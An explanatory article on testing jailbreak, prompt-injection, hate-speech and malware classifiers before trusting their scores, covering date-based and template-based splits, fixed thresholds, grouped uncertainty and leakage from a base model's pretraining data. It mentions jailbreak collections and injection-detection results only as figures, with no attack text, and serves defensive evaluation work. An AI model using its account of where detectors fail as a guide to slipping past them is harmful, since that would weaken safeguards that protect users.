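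## How should a content classifier be tested before its score is trusted?

A good test uses items newer than all of the classifier's training and tuning data, keeps to a threshold chosen beforehand, and reports results separately for familiar and unfamiliar material. Malware researchers worked out much of this procedure. It is harder to apply to prompts and posts, partly because the pretraining data for the classifier's underlying language model may include text about the test items.

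### Start from the claim

Testers should first write down what the score has to show, because that determines the split.

| Claim | Test that could support it |
|---|---|
| It works on more material like the training data | Random split |
| It will work on our traffic for three months without an update | Chronological split with a three-month test period |
| It will work if we retrain it every month | The same, retraining each month on the labels that existed by then |
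| It catches techniques it has never trained on | Family split, repeated with different groups held out |
| It works on other companies' traffic | Source split, repeated with different sources held out |

The claim should also name the exact version of the classifier. Evertz and colleagues ran one hate-speech detection method with three versions of GPT-4 on the same tweets, and recall was 82%, 41% and 62%. The versions differed in what they classified as hate. One of the later ones classified an insult aimed at an unvaccinated person as toxic but not hateful, while the dataset's label was "hate".

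### Dates, copies and groups

Each item needs three dates. The date someone wrote it shows whether the material is new, the date the testers first saw it shows when a developer could have collected it, and the date someone labelled it shows when a developer could have trained on the label.

For prompts, the writing date is often missing, and the collection date is an imperfect substitute. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) sorted webpages by the date a crawler copied them, and they note that a page crawled in 2015 may date from the 1990s. A crawl date is enough to keep late text out of a training set, since a page crawled in 2015 can't contain anything written in 2016. But it can't show that a test prompt is new. A prompt that testers first collected in June may have been online since January, so the training data of a detector trained in March may include it. Testers have to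 look for the earliest copy of each prompt.

Testers should then remove test items that nearly match a training item, at least when measuring performance on new material. To forecast performance on ordinary traffic, they should keep the copies that people would send again. Cleaning can shrink a collection a lot. Piet and colleagues started with 3,219 supposed jailbreaks from JailbreakHub. Removing duplicates left 2,674, of which only 938 were reusable jailbreaks.

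The remaining items need to be grouped by template, author, generator (the model or program that wrote them) and source. A single split may not be able to keep all four kinds of group intact. If prompts A and B share a template, and B and C share an author, all three have to go on the same side of the split, and a few popular templates can link most of the data into one group. In that case, it is better to run a separate split for each kind of group and report all the results.

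### Train on the past, then fix the threshold

Suppose a company trains a detector on prompts from January to June, sets its threshold on prompts from July, and tests it on prompts from August to October. The company must finalize every choice that depends on data, including which features to use and when to stop training, by the end of July. Pendlebury and colleagues state this as a rule that developers must treat the test labels as unknown even during tuning.

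The testers then sort the harmful test items by whether their group occurs in the training data, and report recall for known and new groups along with the share of each. In the 20-template example, they would report 98% recall for known templates and 60% for new ones, as well as the overall 74%. A reader who expects more new templates could then recalculate the overall recall.

To aim for a false positive rate of 0.1%, the company sets the threshold at the score that one in a thousand harmless July prompts exceeds. It keeps that threshold and reports the false positive rate it gets from August to October. Many studies instead choose the threshold using the test set, which is usually what "recall at a 1% false positive rate" means. That is fine for comparing two detectors, but nobody could have known that threshold in July.

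The harmless prompts should come from the same product as the attacks and, in line with TESSERACT's rule about matching dates, from the same months. They should also include the kinds that a classifier tends to flag wrongly. Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts using several different instructions. With one instruction, the model caught 93% of the injections planted in emails, documents and tool output, and flagged 18.9% of harmless items. But it flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in one dataset, and a test without those emails would have missed the worst of the false alarms.

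Measuring a low false positive rate also requires many harmless items. If a detector flags none of 3,000, its true rate is probably somewhere between zero and 0.1%. With 100,000 items and a true rate of 0.1%, a tester would expect about 100 false alarms, give or take 20.

### Uncertainty comes from groups as well as items

A test should report results separately for each month, as in the TESSERACT tests, and for each source. Fomin's pooled AUC of 0.912 on held-out datasets has a 95% confidence interval of 0.911 to 0.915, yet accuracy on individual datasets ranged from 42.8% to 99.6%. The interval is narrow because the test used 105,000 prompts, and it describes how much the AUC might change with other prompts from the same datasets. A company's own traffic is effectively a new dataset, so the range of accuracy across datasets is the better guide to performance on it.

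Templates cause a similar problem. Like the 346 related files in the Neurlux test, prompts from one template count for less than the same number of unrelated ones. A standard correction for groups of equal size is:

effective number of items = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of items, m is the number of items per group, and ρ is the correlation between results within a group. With 400 test prompts from eight templates and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of prompts is 400 / 25.5, or about 16. If the detector catches 75% of the prompts, the margin of error is roughly 21 percentage points. Treating the prompts as independent would give 4 points. With so few templates, even the 21-point estimate is rough, and the best remedy is to collect more templates.

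### Keep a later test set private

The last step is to collect another test set after the developers have finished the classifier, and to keep it private, because later models may be trained on it if it is published. Developers who repeatedly check their score on a private set and adjust the classifier are tuning on that set too, so they should use it rarely and record each use.

Outsiders can't check the labels in a private test set. One compromise is to publish each set when a newer one replaces it. An outside organisation could also hold the set and run the tests.

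None of these splits measures how a classifier performs against an opponent who studies it and adapts.

### What prompts lack

Malware researchers can group samples by antivirus family names, though these are unreliable, but prompts have no agreed families. A jailbreak may combine role-play, a translation and an encoded request, so one researcher could group it by its role-play and another by its encoding. This choice affects the test result because the same prompt can count as new under one grouping and familiar under the other. Testers should publish their grouping rule and check whether a second reasonable rule changes the conclusion.

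Labels are less stable too. Piet and colleagues assume that a prompt's correct label never changes. That is reasonable for a template whose only purpose is to defeat a chatbot's safeguards, but less so for a biology question, which a company may block at launch and allow a few months later. If the policy changes between the training and test periods, a fall in the score combines the effects of new material and new rules.

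Testers can separate changes in the material from changes in the policy by having people label samples of old and new items under both policies. Comparing the samples under the old policy shows how much the material changed, while labels under the new policy show how well the classifier will do in use. People may misjudge old text when they relabel it. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, warn that labels added long after the text was written can be anachronistic.

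### A language model may have read about the test items

Developers often build a content classifier by taking a language model pretrained on a large amount of text and fine-tuning it on labelled examples. Splitting the labelled examples by date keeps later data out of the fine-tuning only. If the pretraining text runs to 2024, the classifier has information from 2024 even if every labelled example is from 2023.

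*Time Machine GPT* (2024) gives the example of a model that links "Enron" with "bankrupt". If someone uses the model to make predictions about a date before the company failed, that link hints at the outcome. Similarly, the training data for a content classifier's base model may include a forum post that explains a jailbreak, or a news story about how an ordinary word became an insult.

In malware detection, a language model's training data may also overlap with the test set. In *Trident*, Saul, Chia and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 write detection rules from the behaviour of Windows malware dated up to September 2019. Their full system combines those rules with a conventional classifier and Gemini's own verdicts. Over the following year, the full system's F1 stayed at 0.975, while the conventional classifier alone fell from 0.975 to 0.91. But Gemini's training data runs to January 2025,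 so it may include security companies' analyses of the test malware. The researchers therefore also tested malware first seen in 2026 and got comparable results. They had no new harmless files, so this check covers missed malware but not false alarms.

### How large is the leak?

No one seems to have measured the leak directly for jailbreak or abuse detectors. The closest evidence comes from other text tasks, where the leak is usually small.

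Luu and colleagues pretrained GPT-2 further on unlabelled text from either an early period or the test period, then fine-tuned it on old labels and tested it on recent items. Scores are F1, except for news summaries, where they measure overlap with a reference summary.

| Task | No extra text | Early text | Text from the test period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party of the politician who wrote a tweet | 48.4 | 47.5 | 50.8 |
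| Type of scientific term | 57.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 |
| Star rating of a restaurant review | 58.3 | 60.1 | 62.3 |
| News summaries | 29.0 | 29.1 | 28.9 |

Both versions in the last two columns were trained on extra text of the same kind, so the difference between them shows the effect of using later text. It ranges from −0.2 to 3.3 points. On the scientific terms, almost all of the improvement came from training on scientific papers of any age. New labels helped far more than new text. Fine-tuning on labeled tweets from the test year raised the score on political tweets from 48.4 to 78.0.

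*A Systematic Analysis on the Temporal Generalization of Language Models* (Ushio and Camacho-Collados, 2024) measured how much ten models gained when their labelled training data included tweets from the test period. If pretraining on text from that period had already prepared a model, it should have gained less than the others. On two tasks involving names, the gains were about the same (3.5% against 3.8%, and 2.1% against 1.9%). On topic classification, the models pretrained on later text gained more (2.0% against 0.6%).

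This comparison wasn't possible for hate speech, because the test used Waseem and Hovy's tweets, and the pretraining text of all ten models extends past the last of those tweets. The models still did worse on the later tweets, so pretraining on text from a period evidently doesn't remove the drop in performance.

Stock prices are a harder case, because later text may report the outcome itself. Yan and colleagues trained 12 small models from scratch, each on webpages up to a different year from 2013 to 2024, and used them to rate 61,290 headlines as good or bad for a company's shares. When a model had not been trained on text from the headline's year, a one-standard-deviation change in its rating went with a difference of 0.283 percentage points in the next day's return. For the 2024 model, which had been trained on text from every year in the test, the difference was 0.330 points, about a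 sixth more. A second family of models showed a smaller increase and a third showed none. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, also found a modest leak of later information in a similar task and stress that its size depends on the model and the application.

These results make it unlikely that training on general text inflates test scores by a very large amount, but they don't rule this out when the test data are prompts. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, and the extra text had no labels. A recent model may have been trained on a whole jailbreak collection along with its labels, which is ordinary contamination and could inflate scores much more.

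### Ways to check for it

The simplest precaution is to test on items written after the base model's training data ends. *Bridging Expert Reasoning and LLM Detection* (2026), for example, describes a detector for malicious software packages that uses GPT-4.1-mini, whose training data ends in June 2024. The detector's accuracy was 98.3% on a test with 959 malicious packages published after January 2025. The model can't have memorised those packages, although the result alone doesn't show whether scores on older packages were inflated.

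Telling the model to ignore what it learned after a certain date is an unreliable alternative. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) explains that language models can't dependably date pieces of their knowledge.

Researchers often compare a model's scores on test items from before and after its training cutoff, and treat a drop on the later items as a sign of contamination. Drift or harder items can also cause a drop. The absence of a drop is hard to interpret too. *Test of Time* (2025) reports no drop for eight models on mathematics and physics questions spanning 26 months, even though the earlier material was available for training.

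A better comparison uses two versions of a model whose training data end on different dates. Suppose the older version catches 80% of jailbreaks from every period, while the newer one catches 90% of those published between the two dates and 84% of those published after both. (These figures are invented.) The newer version improved by 10 points on jailbreaks that only its training data could have covered, and by 4 points on jailbreaks too recent for either version's training data. The extra 6 points are an estimate of the leak, provided the two sets of jailbreaks are otherwise equally easy to improve on.

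Models trained only on text from before a set date offer another check. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) suggests comparing them with ordinary models of similar size, and names Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model behind the jailbreak detector of Piet and colleagues. A researcher could take a model trained on nothing written after 2022, fine-tune it on the first month of Piet and colleagues' 2023 prompts, and see whether its performance declines faster than that of the Llama-based detector. The date-limited model may be weaker overall, so the speed of the decline would be more informative than the gap between the two scores.

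### When a random split is the right test

A random split is correct when the items to classify come from the same pool as the labelled ones. For example, if a platform wants to sort ten million old posts, its staff can label 10,000 chosen at random, then randomly split them into 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. The test score is a fair estimate of performance on the rest of the archive, and a chronological split would only discard information. Pendlebury and colleagues, who did much to discredit random splits for malware, accept them where there is no drift.

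Random splits also help explain why a detector performs badly. If it does badly on a random split, the cause is probably its labels, its features or a shortage of data, and newer training data may not help. If it does well on a random split but badly on later items, the later items differ from the training data in some way, and the tester can look for the difference.

Ushio and Camacho-Collados trained one set of hate-speech classifiers only on tweets up to 3 March 2015 and another on an equally large random mix that included tweets from the test period, 4 to 14 March. The first set was 4.5 points less accurate on average. The mix also contained a larger share of hateful tweets, so the researchers repeated the comparison with equal shares. The average relative improvement from training on the mix fell from 5.2% to 3.1%, and for two of the ten models it disappeared. The difference in shares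 therefore probably explains part of the apparent effect of time, although equalising the shares also meant training on fewer tweets.

They then looked for tweets that every model misclassified when trained without data from the test period, but classified correctly when trained with it. The two examples they print are attacks on a contestant in *My Kitchen Rules*. A chronological score alone would have shown that something went wrong in March 2015, but not that a television show was involved.

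In a related control, Luu and colleagues keep the test set and the amount of training data fixed and vary the age of the training data. Since the test items never change, their difficulty can't explain a difference between the scores.

### When a source split is too harsh

A source split can make a classifier look worse than it would be in use. When Fomin held out Mosscap, the probe's training data lost nearly all its examples of password extraction. A company that expected such attacks would have included some in its training data. The held-out source may also have been labelled under a different policy, and the threshold may be badly placed for it. These are two of the rival explanations for the guard models' losses.

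Fomin acknowledges that the test can be too pessimistic if the held-out datasets are unlike real traffic. It can also be too lenient if the datasets were built by the same methods and real traffic wasn't.

A buyer with its own traffic can learn more by testing the classifier three times: as supplied, with a threshold set on the buyer's past data, and after fine-tuning on a few hundred of the buyer's labelled examples. The second test shows how much of the loss in performance came from where the threshold was set, and the third shows how much fine-tuning would recover.
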